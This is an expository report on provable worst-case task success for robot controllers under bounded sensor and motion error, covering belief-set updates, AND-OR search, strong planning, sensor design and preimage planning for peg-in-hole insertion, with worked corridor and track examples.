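# Provable worst-case task success for robot controllers under sensor uncertainty

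## What it means to guarantee success under sensor error

In robotics, a worst-case guarantee is a proof that a robot reaches its goal under every combination of errors that a stated model allows. The proof doesn't use probabilities. It applies to a controller, the rule that turns sensor readings into commands, and assumes bounded sensor error, meaning that a reading never differs from the true value by more than a stated amount. If a range finder can be off by two centimetres, the proof has to cover a two-centimetre error in the worst direction at the worst moment. Such proofs matter most where a near miss counts as a failure. *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1971) gives the examples of chemical plants that must stay out of a critical region and spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere.

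### The robot against nature

The model behind these proofs has few parts. The state x holds everything about the robot and its surroundings that matters to the task, for instance the position and orientation of a gripper. At each step the robot issues an action u, and the state changes according to a transition rule

x' = f(x, u, w),

where w is a disturbance such as wheel slip. The robot does not see x'. It gets a reading, which at any state x has the form

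y = h(x, v),

where v is the sensor error. The disturbance w can take any value in a known set W and the error v any value in a known set V, and the model attaches no likelihood to any of these values.

LaValle and Hutchinson (1998), in *An Objective-Based Framework for Motion Planning under Sensing and Control Uncertainties*, treat the task as a game between the robot and nature, an imagined opponent that picks every w and every v. In their worked examples, the robot is a polygon sliding among obstacles in a plane. At every time step, nature chooses anew how far to turn the robot's commanded direction of travel, up to a fixed maximum angle, and how much to falsify the readings of its position and force sensors, also within limits.

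In the game that Bertsekas and Rhodes describe, nature picks the starting state, then the controller and nature take turns, with the controller picking an action and nature picking a disturbance. Both know everything that has happened so far if sensing is perfect, but with sensor error only nature does. Because nature moves after the controller, the controller needs a single action that works against every disturbance that might follow. A winning strategy is a rule for choosing actions based on past sensor readings that reaches the goal whatever nature chooses.

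The opponent is a modelling device and doesn't imply that disturbances such as wheel slip are intentional. A strategy that succeeds against an all-seeing adversary also succeeds despite bad luck, a miscalibrated sensor or a steady draught, provided they all stay within W and V. Chatterjee and Doyen (2011) make the same point about games in general in *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games*. A player can force against a less observant opponent anything it can force against one with perfect observation, so assuming perfect observation is conservative.

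### The belief set and its update

The robot has only a record of its past actions and readings to go on. From that record one can compute the belief set, the set of all states consistent with it. LaValle (2020), in *11.2.2 Nondeterministic Information Spaces*, a section of his textbook on planning, gives the computation in two steps. Suppose the belief set is B and the robot takes action u. First, push every member of B through the action: replace each x by F(x, u), the set of all states f(x, u, w) that some allowed w could produce, and take the union of the results. Then the reading y' arrives. Let H(y') be the set of states that could have produced it with some allowed error v, and keep only the members that lie in H(y'):

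B' = ( union of F(x, u) over all x in B ) ∩ H(y').

The first step usually enlarges the set, because the disturbance can take each state to many possible next states. The second step either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged.

LaValle's example has three states, which one can picture as stations 0, 1 and 2 on a circular track. The robot can command a move of −1, 0 or +1 stations, the disturbance adds 0 or 1 station to that move, and the sensor reports the station's number plus an error of 0, 1 or 2. Readings therefore range from 0 to 4. Suppose the robot starts at either station 0 or station 2, so its belief set is {0, 2}. A first reading of 2 is possible at every station, so the set stays the same. The command +1 takes station 0 to 1 or 2, and station 2 to 0 or 1, so the belief set grows to all three stations. If the next reading is 3, station 0 is ruled out and {1, 2} remains. A reading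 of 4 would have left only station 2, since no other station can produce it.

A variant of the example shows why the robot's choices have to depend on this set. In this variant there is no disturbance, so every command moves the robot exactly as far as it should, and the goal is station 1. The right command is +1 from station 0 and −1 from station 2. But if every reading so far was 2, the record is identical in both cases, and a rule that works from the record must issue the same command in both. Because the true state can influence the choice only through the readings, a command is sound only if it is sound for every member of the belief set.

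The robot gains nothing by acting on the full record instead of the belief set, even though the record holds at least as much information. The formula above uses only the old belief set, the latest action and the latest reading, so two histories that end in the same belief set leave the robot with the same prospects. The record also grows at every step, whereas a system with n states has only 2^n − 1 non-empty belief sets, however long the robot runs. LaValle and Hutchinson conclude that a planner can treat the belief sets as the states of a new, larger problem in which the robot always knows its current state.

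Reaching a goal does not always require a small belief set. If the goal in the variant is "station 1 or station 2", the command −1 succeeds immediately, because it maps {0, 2} to {2, 1}. The robot reaches the goal even though it has no record of which station it started from or which one it reached. LaValle gives a larger puzzle of this kind, with no sensor, in *11.3.1 Basic Nondeterministic Examples*.

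The robot's whole belief set must lie inside the goal when it stops. This is stricter than passing through the goal at some point. In the earlier example with station 1 as the goal, suppose the robot commands +1 twice. If it starts at station 0, it visits station 1 after the first move, and if it starts at station 2, it visits station 1 after the second. It is certain to pass through the goal, but if the sensor keeps returning 2, it cannot tell when to stop. LaValle and Hutchinson, following earlier work by Michael Erdmann, distinguish reachability from recognizability and count a goal as achieved only if the robot is certain to halt in it.

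Some tasks concern only the belief set. In *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*, Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025) use the same set-valued model and consider the task of finding out one's own position. They distinguish between requiring the robot to determine its position at some moment and never lose it again, and allowing the robot to lose its position as long as it always recovers it later. A run in which the robot keeps losing and recovering its position meets only the second requirement.

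### Every case, probability one, probability at least 1 − d

People use "guarantee" for promises of quite different strength. The three stations are enough to show the differences, still with exact motion, the goal at station 1 and the start at station 0 or 2.

Suppose first that the sensor error can only be 0 or 1. Station 0 then produces a reading of 0 or 1, and station 2 produces a reading of 2 or 3. The robot can identify its station from one reading, so it makes the right move and reaches the goal whichever station it is at and whichever error occurs. Throughout this report, a worst-case guarantee means success in every possible case.

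With the original error set of 0, 1 and 2, the guarantee disappears. The sensor can return 2 forever, and no sequence of moves helps, because every station can produce a 2. If we also assume that the three errors are equally likely and independent, the robot can succeed with probability one by waiting where it is until it gets a reading other than 2 and then moving. Each reading is uninformative with probability 1/3, so the chance of n uninformative readings in a row is (1/3)^n, which shrinks towards zero. An endless run of 2s is still possible in this model, but it has probability zero.

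If the task leaves time for only five readings, the same strategy succeeds with probability at least 1 − (1/3)^5, or about 0.996. This guarantee has the form "at least 1 − d", where d is the accepted chance of failure, here 1/243.

Success with probability one is a weaker guarantee than success in every case because it places no limit on time. In the example, the robot needs one and a half readings on average, but no fixed number of readings is certain to be enough. LaValle and Hutchinson give a more extreme illustration, in which motion errors are so severe that the robot wanders at random whatever it commands. Any strategy then reaches many goals with probability one, so more uncertainty seems to make the robot easier to control, but the time taken can be arbitrarily long.

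The probabilistic guarantees also depend on the error statistics, particularly independence. If the sensor at station 0 has a fixed offset of 2, the hundredth reading is as useless as the first, so waiting does not help. LaValle and Hutchinson assume in their probabilistic examples that errors are independent from one step to the next, and they warn that this will not hold in some applications. A guarantee of success in every case holds for any distribution of errors, correlated or not, as long as the errors stay inside the sets.

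The three promises also differ as mathematical problems. To succeed in every case, a strategy needs to remember only the belief set. Chatterjee and Doyen proved that in games that combine chance with an opponent, a player who does not randomise may need to remember more than the belief set to win with probability one. An algorithm can still decide in exponential time whether such a winning strategy exists. But no algorithm can decide in general whether some strategy reaches the target with probability at least 1/2, even when the game involves only chance and no opponent.

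Some models combine probabilistic and worst-case uncertainty. In *Resource-Constrained Robotic Planning in the face of Mixed Uncertainty* (2026), an action leads with known probabilities to one of several sets of states, and an adversarial nature chooses the outcome within that set. A planner can then use statistics for the errors where they are available and worst-case reasoning for the rest.

### Success and safety

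A success guarantee means that the robot will reach the goal, while a safety guarantee means only that it will avoid forbidden states. Safety requires that no belief set along the way contains a forbidden state, and success requires that the last belief set lies entirely inside the goal.

Safety does not guarantee success, and the standard example is a robot that never moves. On the circular track with exact motion, a robot that always commands 0 stays where it began. If neither station 0 nor station 2 is forbidden, it is safe but never reaches station 1. Standing still is not always safe, though. With LaValle's disturbance restored, the command 0 may move the robot by one station, and a drone that stops its rotors falls. A plan can also be certain to reach its goal but unsafe, because its route passes through a region the robot should have avoided.

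Bertsekas and Rhodes treat the two problems together. In the first, the controller must bring the state into a target set at a final time N. In the second, it must keep the state inside a "target tube", a sequence of allowed sets, one for each time step. The second problem is more general, because it reduces to the first when every set except the last is the whole state space. If the earlier sets exclude the forbidden states and the last set is the goal, a single proof establishes both safety and success. Over a fixed number of steps, the mathematics of safety and success is therefore much the same, and what a proof establishes depends on the sets chosen. If the tube does not end in the goal, the proof does not show whether the robot finishes its task.

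### Origins in control theory and robot assembly

The idea came into robotics from control theory. *A minimax control problem for sampled linear systems* (Witsenhausen, 1968) seeks the control law that minimizes the greatest possible cost over all disturbances within a bound. Its controller receives the true state at fixed times, so there is no sensor error. Bertsekas and Rhodes added noisy measurements in 1971, but for that case they could give only sufficient conditions, which may reject a target the controller could reach. *Sufficiently informative functions and the minimax feedback control of uncertain dynamic systems* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1973) studies when a controller can work from a summary of its record, such as the belief set, and split into a part that computes the summary and a part that acts on it. *Automatic Synthesis of Fine-Motion Strategies for Robots* (Lozano-Perez, Mason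 and Taylor, 1984) applies the same kind of reasoning to robot assembly, deriving motions for fitting parts together from the geometry of the parts and explicit estimates of sensing and control error. This approach led to planning with preimages, the sets of starting states from which one commanded motion is certain to stop in the goal. A companion paper, *Automatic Planning of Fine Motions* (Mason, 1983), states that a good strategy has to work wherever in the initial set the true position lies. Donald's *Error Detection and Recovery for Robot Motion Planning with Uncertainty* later added errors in the robot's model of the geometry around it.

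### What the guarantee rests on

According to LaValle and Hutchinson, the main attraction of assuming bounded errors is that it requires no statistics. An engineer has to supply only a limit on the error, which is often easier to obtain than a distribution. LaValle and Hutchinson consider the guarantee useful "if the uncertainty model is correct", especially where failure carries a severe penalty.

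The three-station example shows what happens when the error exceeds the claimed bound. Suppose the engineer claims that the sensor error is 0 or 1, but the robot, standing at station 0, gets an error of 2, so the reading is 2. Under the claimed bound, station 0 cannot produce that reading, so the update removes the true state and leaves {2}. The robot then commands −1, which takes it from station 0 round the track to station 2, where it stops with the belief set {1}. The robot is at the wrong station even though every step of the proof was valid, and no reading up to that point has contradicted the belief set.

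A more cautious engineer would have claimed an error of 0, 1 or 2. That bound is true, but no winning strategy exists under it. LaValle and Hutchinson acknowledge that many tasks have no guaranteed plan, in which case a planner has to settle for reaching the goal with some probability.

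## Searching the tree of actions and sensor readings

If a robot has finitely many states, actions and readings, a computer can determine by search whether a winning strategy exists. The search builds a tree of belief sets, starting from the set of states in which the robot might begin. The tree alternates between robot nodes and nature nodes. At a robot node, the planner chooses an action and needs only one that works. At a nature node, a reading arrives after the robot has acted, and the plan must succeed for every possible reading. Computer scientists call this an AND-OR tree, with robot nodes as the OR nodes and nature nodes as the AND nodes.

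The tree needs no separate nodes for disturbances, because the belief-set update already puts all their possible outcomes into one set. Only the sensor readings split that set into branches.

### When a belief set counts as won

Let G be the goal, and let B(u, y) be the belief set that results when the robot starts from B, takes action u and gets reading y. Then:

- B is won within 0 moves if B lies inside G.
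- B is won within n + 1 moves if it is won within n moves, or if there is some action u such that B(u, y) is won within n moves for every reading y that can follow.

A belief set is won if it is won within some finite number of moves, and a winning strategy exists exactly when the starting set is won.

The move count prevents circular reasoning. Suppose that moving left from set A leads to set C, and moving right from C leads back to A. Without the count, one could call A and C won, each because the other is, although the robot only moves back and forth between them. With the count, every chain of reasons must end at the goal.

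Planners constantly use the fact that if B is won, so is every subset of B. This holds because the plan for B already handles every state in the subset.

A version of the rule with costs appears in the work of Bonet and Geffner (2000), in *Planning with Incomplete Information as Heuristic Search in Belief Space*. If V(B) is the lowest cost that the robot can be sure not to exceed from B, and c(u) is the cost of action u, then V(B) = 0 inside the goal and otherwise

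V(B) = min over u of [ c(u) + max over y of V(B(u, y)) ].

The robot chooses actions to minimize V(B), while nature chooses sensor readings to maximize it. When every move adds 1 to the total, V(B) is the number of moves the robot needs under the worst readings, or infinity if no winning strategy exists.

### A corridor with eight cells

A robot in a corridor with cells 1 to 8 and a wall at each end must stop in cell 5. It can move one cell left or right. Its moves are exact, except that a move into a wall leaves it where it is, and it can't detect the bump. It isn't given its starting cell. Its sensor reports the cell number with an error of at most one, so readings run from 0 to 9.

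One plan doesn't use the sensor. Seven moves left bring the robot to cell 1 from anywhere in the corridor, and four moves right then take it to cell 5. The seven moves left shrink the belief set from eight cells to one because the wall stops the robot at cell 1, wherever it started. Moving seven cells right and then three left also works, and takes one move fewer.

A first reading saves moves. If it is y, the robot can't be beyond cell y + 1, or beyond cell 8, so min(y, 7) moves left are enough to reach cell 1. The robot can also use the right wall when that is closer. The totals, including the moves back to cell 5, are:

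| First reading | Possible cells | Moves via left wall | Moves via right wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 1, 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 9 | 7 |
| 6 | 5, 6, 7 | 10 | 6 |
| 7 | 6, 7, 8 | 11 | 5 |
| 8 | 7, 8 | 11 | 4 |
| 9 | 8 | 11 | 3 |

The worst first reading is 4, which takes eight moves either way. The belief set is then {3, 4, 5}, and moving left changes it to {2, 3, 4}, where five readings are possible. A reading of 1 leaves only cell 2, a reading of 2 leaves {2, 3}, a reading of 3 leaves all three cells, a reading of 4 leaves {3, 4}, and a reading of 5 leaves only cell 4. The plan must succeed after any of these readings, and a plan that works for {2, 3, 4} does, because the other four results are subsets of it. Two more moves left give {1, 2, 3} and then {1, 2}, and each time at least one possible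 reading rules out no cells. A fourth move left gives {1}, and four moves right finish the task.

No plan can guarantee success in fewer than eight moves from {3, 4, 5}. Three neighbouring cells always share a possible reading, so in the worst case every reading after the first is useless, and the robot has to move against a wall until its three possible positions become one. Other readings can shorten the task. For example, if the reading after the first move left is 1, the robot is in cell 2 and needs only three more moves. A plan that branches on readings can finish early in such cases without weakening its guarantee.

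If the corridor has no walls and continues in both directions, no winning strategy exists. Suppose the first reading is 4, which leaves {3, 4, 5}. Whatever the robot does, these three cells become three other neighbouring cells, and nature can return the number of the middle one. Robots that started in cells 3, 4 and 5 would then get identical readings for ever, issue identical commands and stay one cell apart, so at most one of them could stop in cell 5. In the recursion, no set of three neighbouring cells lies inside the goal, and every action allows a reading that leads to another such set, so none of these sets is ever won.

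Suppose the walls are back, but nature can cancel moves. If it can cancel all of them, a robot that starts in cell 3 stays there, and even a perfect sensor would not help. A single cancellation is enough to make every plan fail. With correct readings and no cancellations, a robot that starts in cell 4 and follows a working plan eventually makes a last move into cell 5, reads 5 and stops. If nature cancels that last move but still returns 5, the robot is in cell 4 or cell 6, so the reading is within the allowed error. The record is the same as before, so the robot stops in the wrong cell.

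### The search step by step

Bertoli, Cimatti and Roveri (2001), in *Conditional Planning under Partial Observability as Heuristic-Symbolic Search in Belief Space*, describe an algorithm that builds only as much of the tree as it needs. In outline:

1. Make the starting belief set the root, and open a pool of solved sets that at first contains only the goal.
2. Pick a node that has not yet been expanded.
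3. If its belief set lies inside a solved set, mark it won and attach the plan already found for the larger set.
4. Otherwise expand it. Add a child for every action that is possible in all of its states, and split sets according to the readings that could arrive.
5. If a new set is identical to one of its ancestors, mark that node as failed, because the path has gone in a circle.
6. Pass results upward. A robot node is won when one of its actions is won, and a nature node when all of its readings are won.
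7. Stop when the root is won, or when the search has ruled out every way of winning it.

Step 5 loses no solutions. Zhang and Shell (2020), in *Abstractions for computing all robotic sensors*, prove for a closely related model that if a plan visits the same belief set more than once, another plan can act at the first visit as the original did at the last, skipping the steps in between. Rintanen's lecture slides on planning give a stricter rule that also discards a new set if it contains one of its ancestors. A plan that wins from the new set would also win from that ancestor, so the moves between them are unnecessary.

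A won set is won wherever it appears in the tree, but a set that failed because its only way forward led back to an ancestor may succeed when the search reaches it by another route. Bertoli and colleagues therefore store each failure with the ancestors that caused it.

They illustrate the algorithm with a room of four positions, north-west, north-east, south-west and south-east. The robot has to reach the south-west position. It starts in one of the two western positions, which its wall sensors can't tell apart because of an extra wall. After moving east, it can tell whether it is in the north-east or south-east by checking for a wall to the north. If it goes straight back west without using this reading, it returns to the starting set of possible positions, so the search marks that branch as failed. From the north-east the robot goes south and then west, and from the south-east it just goes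 west. The belief set "south-east" appears twice in the tree, once after a sensor reading and once after the move south, but the search has to solve it only once.

To extract the plan, the planner keeps the winning action at each robot node and every reading at each nature node. Branches that arrive at the same belief set can share the rest of the plan, which makes the plan much smaller. In the largest case of the Ring benchmark, Bertoli and colleagues obtained a plan with 250 belief sets that covers about 7 × 10^23 branches. The search took 21 seconds on a 300 MHz computer.

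The planner also has to decide how often to branch. Rintanen points out that splitting sets at every opportunity quickly produces enormous plans, while not splitting them risks missing a plan that exists. Trying every combination isn't feasible. In the corridor, a planner that never splits still finds the ten-move plan, but the robot then makes all ten moves even when a first reading of 9 would have let it finish in three.

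A search can save effort by expanding promising sets first. Bonet and Geffner estimate how many moves a belief set needs by assuming that the robot can see its state, finding the fewest moves to the goal from each member, and taking the largest of these numbers. For {3, 4, 5} in the corridor, the estimate is 2, because cell 3 is two moves from the goal, but the true value is 8. The estimate is never too high, so a search that uses it can still find a shortest plan. But it leaves out the extra moves needed when the robot doesn't know its position, which make up six of the eight moves here.

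### Strong planning and how it performed

Planning researchers use the term "strong planning" for finding a plan with a worst-case guarantee. *Strong Planning under Partial Observability* (Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues, 2006) is the fullest treatment. It proves that its search over belief sets always terminates, that every plan the search returns is correct (soundness), and that the search finds a plan whenever one exists (completeness). Because the search is complete, a failed search means that no such plan exists for the model, and the engineer has to change the robot, the task or the assumed errors.

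The MBP planner stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that describe a set through yes-or-no tests. Suppose twenty yes-or-no facts describe a state, and one of them is whether a door is open. The door is open in more than 500,000 of the possible states, but a diagram needs only one test to represent that set. The planner can apply an action to the whole set without listing its members. The diagrams compress each belief set, but they don't reduce the number of different belief sets.

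The order of the search greatly affects both the search time and the length of the plan. In a 2001 report, Bertoli and colleagues compared two orders within MBP. Depth-first search follows a single path to its end before trying another, while the other search keeps many paths open and favours belief sets that recur in the tree. In a 20-by-20 empty room with an unknown start, the depth-first search took 0.38 seconds, but its longest branch had 381 steps. The other search took 102 seconds and cut the longest branch to 89 steps. In a room with a region the robot can't leave once it enters, the depth-first search could run past the one-hour limit, because it explored the whole trap before trying a different first move. The other search finished in 0.05 seconds.

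In 2006 Bertoli and colleagues tested several search strategies on a wide selection of benchmarks. The strategy that performed best throughout combined estimates of the distance to the goal with a preference for reducing the robot's uncertainty. They report that MBP outperformed the other leading planners of the time, often by orders of magnitude. This is good evidence that the method can solve sizeable finite problems, but weaker evidence about physical robots. Someone must first turn continuous motion and real sensor errors into a finite model, and the proof covers only that model.

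### Sampling the robot's moves and sampling nature's

A robot arm or a car has infinitely many possible states and commands, so a planner can't list them all. Many motion planners try a random sample instead. How this affects the guarantee depends on whether the planner samples the robot's actions or the sensor readings.

*A Sampling-Based Strategy Planner for Nondeterministic Hybrid Systems* (Lahijanian, Kavraki and Vardi, 2014) describes a planner that samples the robot's commands. A hybrid system moves continuously but sometimes switches between modes. The paper's example is a car with three gears and a faulty gearbox, so that a shift from second to third may end in first. The planner grows a tree by simulating random commands, and wherever a switch could go wrong, it adds a branch for every possible outcome. It then chooses the commands that leave the fewest branches outside the goal.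 In a second phase, it tries to connect those branches to parts of the tree that already reach the goal.

If no failing branch is left, the strategy is guaranteed to succeed within the model. This holds even if the planner tries only some of the robot's commands, because the tree still contains every possible outcome of the commands it tries. If failing branches remain, a better plan may exist among the untried commands. The guarantee doesn't cover sensor error, because the method assumes that the robot knows its state and that only the mode switches are uncertain.

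Planners for contact tasks include uncertainty about the robot's position. In *Motion Generation With Environmental Constraints*, Páll and Brock (2026) describe ConCERRT, a planner they first published with a colleague in 2018. It represents a belief as a set of sample robot configurations, 20 in their experiments, and simulates each action on all of them with random motion errors. The robot may move freely, move until it touches something, or slide along a surface. Touching a surface reduces uncertainty by bringing different possible positions together, much as the corridor wall does.

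After each action, ConCERRT groups the samples by the contact readings they would produce. If a gripper could touch a surface with its left finger, its right finger or both, the belief splits into three, and each part needs its own continuation. The planner keeps one list of beliefs that still need a plan and another of beliefs that already have one. A belief on the first list only has to reach the goal or join any belief on the second, so the remaining cases get easier as the second list grows. Páll and Brock argue that plans without branches can handle moderate motion error by using contact, but that larger errors also require branching on contact readings. They evaluated the planners in simulation on a simple gripper and a seven-joint arm.

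When the first list is empty, ConCERRT gives the plan a success probability of 100%. That figure covers only the sampled outcomes, so it is not a worst-case guarantee. The motion errors come from a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, and 20 samples can miss an outcome that matters. For example, 20 independent samples will miss an outcome that occurs in 5% of cases with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%, and the tree will then have no branch for it. ConCERRT also assumes an exact model of the surroundings and perfect contact sensing. Replacing the samples with sets that contain every allowed error would restore the worst-case guarantee, but the planner would have to compute how those sets change shape during contact.

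### Searching for the sensor and the plan together

Zhang and Shell ask which sensors would make a guaranteed plan possible, rather than taking the sensor as given. In their example, a wheeled robot starts in one of three possible poses and must reach a charging station while avoiding a stairwell. A camera that recognises two coloured locations is enough, and so is a simple distance sensor or a short-range laser scanner, each with a different plan. With the distance sensor, the robot never learns which of two starting poses it had, but it reaches a charging station from both. If bumping into walls does no harm, the robot can manage without any sensor, but it needs many more steps.

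The algorithm represents a sensor by the observations it can confuse. Observations that can produce the same reading belong to a common group, and groups may overlap, as they do for a noisy sensor. The algorithm builds a tree of belief sets in which each nature node has a branch for every group of observations that some possible sensor might fail to separate. It then works up from the goal and records at each node which sensors would suffice from there. At a robot node, it combines the lists from the different actions, since the robot needs only one action that works. At a nature node, it keeps only the sensors that work on every branch they can produce.

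The planner must also check that its sensor choices agree across the whole tree, because the robot carries the same sensor throughout the task. A sensor that confuses two observations at one point in the plan must confuse them wherever both can occur, so the planner can't choose the most convenient sensor separately for each branch.

A designer can use this kind of search to learn how accurate a sensor must be. In the corridor with walls, an exact sensor lets the robot finish within four moves, a sensor with an error of one cell within eight, and no sensor at all within ten. If the robot has ten moves, it needs no sensor, and if it has seven, an error of one cell is too large. Finding every adequate sensor is much harder than checking one. Zhang and Shell implemented the search and solved only small problems, even after finding a way to represent families of sensors by a single member.

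### Games with a real attacker

Nature is normally an imagined opponent, but a real attacker may be interfering with the sensors. *Qualitative Planning in Imperfect Information Games with Active Sensing* (Kulkarni, Han and colleagues, 2021) studies a robot that chooses both its next action and which sensors to consult, while an attacker who knows the true state can block some of the readings. The robot again plans with belief sets. Because its actions have random outcomes, it aims only to reach the goal with probability one.

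Kulkarni and colleagues study a robot that mistakes the attacks for random sensor failures. Like the robot that waits for an informative reading on the circular track, it may conclude that it will succeed with probability one, even though an attacker can block the reading it needs every time. Their algorithm finds situations in which the robot believes its plan is certain to succeed but the attacker can prevent it from ever finishing.

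*Reactive Synthesis of Sensor Revealing Strategies in Hypergames on Graphs* (Udupa, Hemida and colleagues, 2024) considers a defender with one sensor that the attacker doesn't know about. Using that sensor reveals it, and after a limited delay the attacker can interfere with it too. The algorithm works backward from the part of the game after the sensor is revealed to determine when, if ever, the defender should use it. In some situations the defender can reach the goal with probability one only by keeping the sensor secret at first. Such a guarantee depends on the attacker's knowledge as well as its abilities, so it no longer holds if the attacker learns about the sensor in advance.

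## Planning backward from the goal through contact and geometry

A peg on its way into a hole has infinitely many possible positions, so a planner can't list its belief sets as it can for a robot in a corridor. Preimage planning uses geometry instead. The planner computes the goal's preimage, the set of positions from which one commanded motion is certain to stop in the goal, and then treats that preimage as the goal of an earlier motion. It repeats this until one preimage covers every position where the peg might start. Mason worked out which plans this method can find.

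### The peg as a point

If an upright peg moves in a vertical plane without turning, one reference point determines its position, so the planner can shrink the peg to that point and enlarge the obstacles to compensate. A 20 mm peg above a 21 mm hole becomes a point above a slot 1 mm wide. The space in which this point moves is the peg's configuration space.

The planner also represents the errors as shapes. A commanded direction becomes a cone, because the peg may travel at any angle within the control error. A position reading becomes a disc centered on the reported point, with the largest sensor error as its radius.

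The robot must also yield when the peg touches something. Mason assumes the control law f = b(v − s), where s is the commanded velocity, v the actual velocity and f the contact force. In free space, f is zero and the peg moves as commanded. Against a surface, the peg keeps only the part of the commanded velocity that runs along the surface, and friction may stop that too. The peg sticks whenever its commanded direction is within arctan μ of the inward surface normal, where μ is the coefficient of friction.

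### Computing one preimage

In Mason's example, the control error and the friction angle are both 15°, which corresponds to a μ of about 0.27. The goal is the bottom of the slot. Suppose the command is straight down. The peg may then stick on the flat surface beside the hole, but it always slides on the slot's vertical walls. Erdmann (1984), in *On Motion Planning with Uncertainty*, gives an algorithm that turns such facts into a region:

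1. Mark every corner where the peg could stick, every corner at the end of a non-goal edge where it could stick, and every corner where it could slide off the goal.
2. At each marked corner, draw the cone of possible directions in reverse. This cone contains all the points from which the peg could arrive at that corner.
3. Start at the goal and trace along obstacle edges and the sides of the cones, staying outside the cones, until the outline closes.

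Here the algorithm marks the slot's two upper corners. The outline runs up each wall to its corner, then leans 15° inward from vertical until the two sides meet. The region is the slot plus a triangle above its opening. For a slot 1 mm wide, the triangle is 0.5 / tan 15°, or about 1.9 mm, high.

Even this small region depends on contact with the walls. *Backprojections* (LaValle, 2020) compares a similar hole with and without sliding. If touching a wall counted as failure, the triangle would have to stand on the bottom of the slot, and in any slot deeper than 1.9 mm the peg would have to start inside the hole.

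Tilting the command changes the region:

| Tilt from straight down | Effect of the worst errors | Positions from which the peg is certain to reach the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30° | It may stick on the surface beside the hole | The slot and a small triangle above it |
| Between 30° and 60° | It slides on both the surface and the walls | The slot, the surface on one side and a large wedge above that surface |
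| From 60° to just under 75° | It may stick on a wall | A small wedge at the bottom of the slot |
| 75° or more | It may travel level or upward | Only the bottom itself |

If the commanded motion is 45° down to the left, a peg that lands anywhere to the right of the hole slides left and drops in. The starting positions that guarantee success form a wedge that extends to the right without limit. Its upper boundary rises at 30° from the hole's upper left corner, because a peg that starts above that line might pass over the hole.

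If e is the control error and φ the friction angle, the tilt must be greater than e + φ for the peg to slide on the surface, and less than 90° − (e + φ) for it to slide on the walls. A tilt can meet both conditions only when e + φ is below 45°. With a friction coefficient μ of 0.5, for example, φ is about 26.6°, so the control error must stay below about 18.4°.

### Chaining two motions

If the peg may start well to the left or right of the hole, one motion isn't enough, because the wedge doesn't cover the left side. The planner takes the wedge as its new goal and tries a command 45° down to the right. This motion leads into the wedge from anywhere in the plane. A peg high above the hole descends into the wedge, and a peg that lands to the left of the hole slides right until it drops into the slot, which is also part of the wedge. Once inside the wedge, the peg can't leave under this command.

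The plan is therefore to move down to the right and then down to the left. The robot first aims to one side of the hole so that it knows which way to slide back. It can end the first motion after a fixed time, long enough for the peg to enter the wedge even along the slowest possible path. It ends the second when the peg stops moving, since only the hole can hold the peg still within the wedge.

*A Fine-Motion Planning Algorithm* (Turk, 1985) describes a working planner for parts that move in two dimensions. The planner divides the task into regions, calculates which commands are certain to carry the part from each region into the next, and searches the resulting graph for a sequence that reaches the goal. It also calculates where and when the robot should switch commands.

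### Reaching the goal and recognising it

Erdmann's algorithm computes a backprojection, the set of positions from which the peg is certain to reach the goal. A preimage also requires the robot to be able to detect when to stop. Erdmann describes a straight-down insertion with a position sensor too coarse to distinguish the bottom of the hole from the top. When the peg stops, the robot can't determine whether the peg is at the bottom or caught on an upper corner.

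As on the circular track, the peg can pass through its goal without the robot knowing when to stop. Suppose the peg slides along a rail at an exactly known speed, and the robot must stop it on a strip 4 mm long using a position sensor that can be off by 3 mm. The peg will cross the strip from any starting point on the near side. But if it may have started at either of two points 5 mm apart, the sensor can keep reporting the position midway between the two possibilities, an error of only 2.5 mm in either case. The peg is never on the strip in both cases at the same time, so no stopping time is right for both. If there were a wall at the far end of the strip, the robot could push until the peg stopped.

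The stopping rule is therefore part of the plan. In Mason's version, the robot starts with a list of every path the peg could take, given its possible starting positions and directions. It permanently deletes each path that conflicts with a reading, and stops as soon as the current positions on all remaining paths lie inside one goal. This is the belief-set update in continuous form. Remembering the deletions can save a motion. In Mason's example, two possible paths separate far enough for the sensor to distinguish them, then come close together again near the goal. A robot that remembers the earlier reading finishes in one motion, while one that uses only the current reading needs two.

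With such a rule, a preimage depends on what the robot knows at the start. On the rail, any stretch of starting positions up to 4 mm long is a preimage of the strip, because the robot can stop by the clock. Two such stretches more than 6 mm apart also form a preimage together, since the first reading shows which one contains the peg. The whole near side of the rail does not. Mason writes P_R(G) for the positions in a set R from which the robot can be sure of reaching G if all it knows at first is that it is in R. The set R is a valid preimage exactly when

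R = P_R(G).

This equation can test a proposed set, but it gives no method for finding one, because R appears on both sides.

Erdmann (1986), in *Using Backprojections for Fine Motion Planning with Uncertainty*, makes the calculation practical by separating reaching the goal from recognising it. The backprojection ignores sensor error and covers only reaching. To handle recognition, Erdmann divides the goal into parts that the robot can recognise and backprojects from those. If the robot has only a position sensor with error ε, it can be sure of recognising a region when it is at least 2ε inside the region's boundary, because the reading may be ε from the true position and the other positions that fit the reading may be another ε away.

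The same problem arises when the goal is a preimage from a later motion. Erdmann considers an edge in open space with a triangular backprojection for each commanded direction. Together the triangles fill a circular region, and from every point in it some direction is guaranteed to reach the edge. But a robot that knows only that it is in the region may not know which direction to choose. Shrinking each triangle by 2ε solves this problem but makes the region smaller.

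Erdmann acknowledges that this shrinking is stricter than necessary, because it ignores earlier readings. On the rail it removes the whole 4 mm strip, even though a robot whose starting position is known well enough can stop there by timing its motion. A planner that relies on shrunken backprojections can therefore miss a plan that exists.

### Mason's completeness result

Mason proved that his planning procedure is "bounded-complete", meaning that if some program of at most N straight, compliant motions is certain to reach the goal, the procedure finds one. If it finds nothing within N motions, therefore, no such program exists.

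The argument is by induction. For a single motion, the rule stops the robot as soon as every path that fits the readings is in the goal. If errors can keep that moment from ever coming, any other rule that stops the robot might stop it outside the goal. For N motions, if the first motion isn't certain to end in a set from which N − 1 further motions are enough, it may end in a set from which, by the previous step, no program of N − 1 motions works. The procedure therefore finds a plan with the fewest motions in the worst case, although another plan may finish sooner when the errors are favourable.

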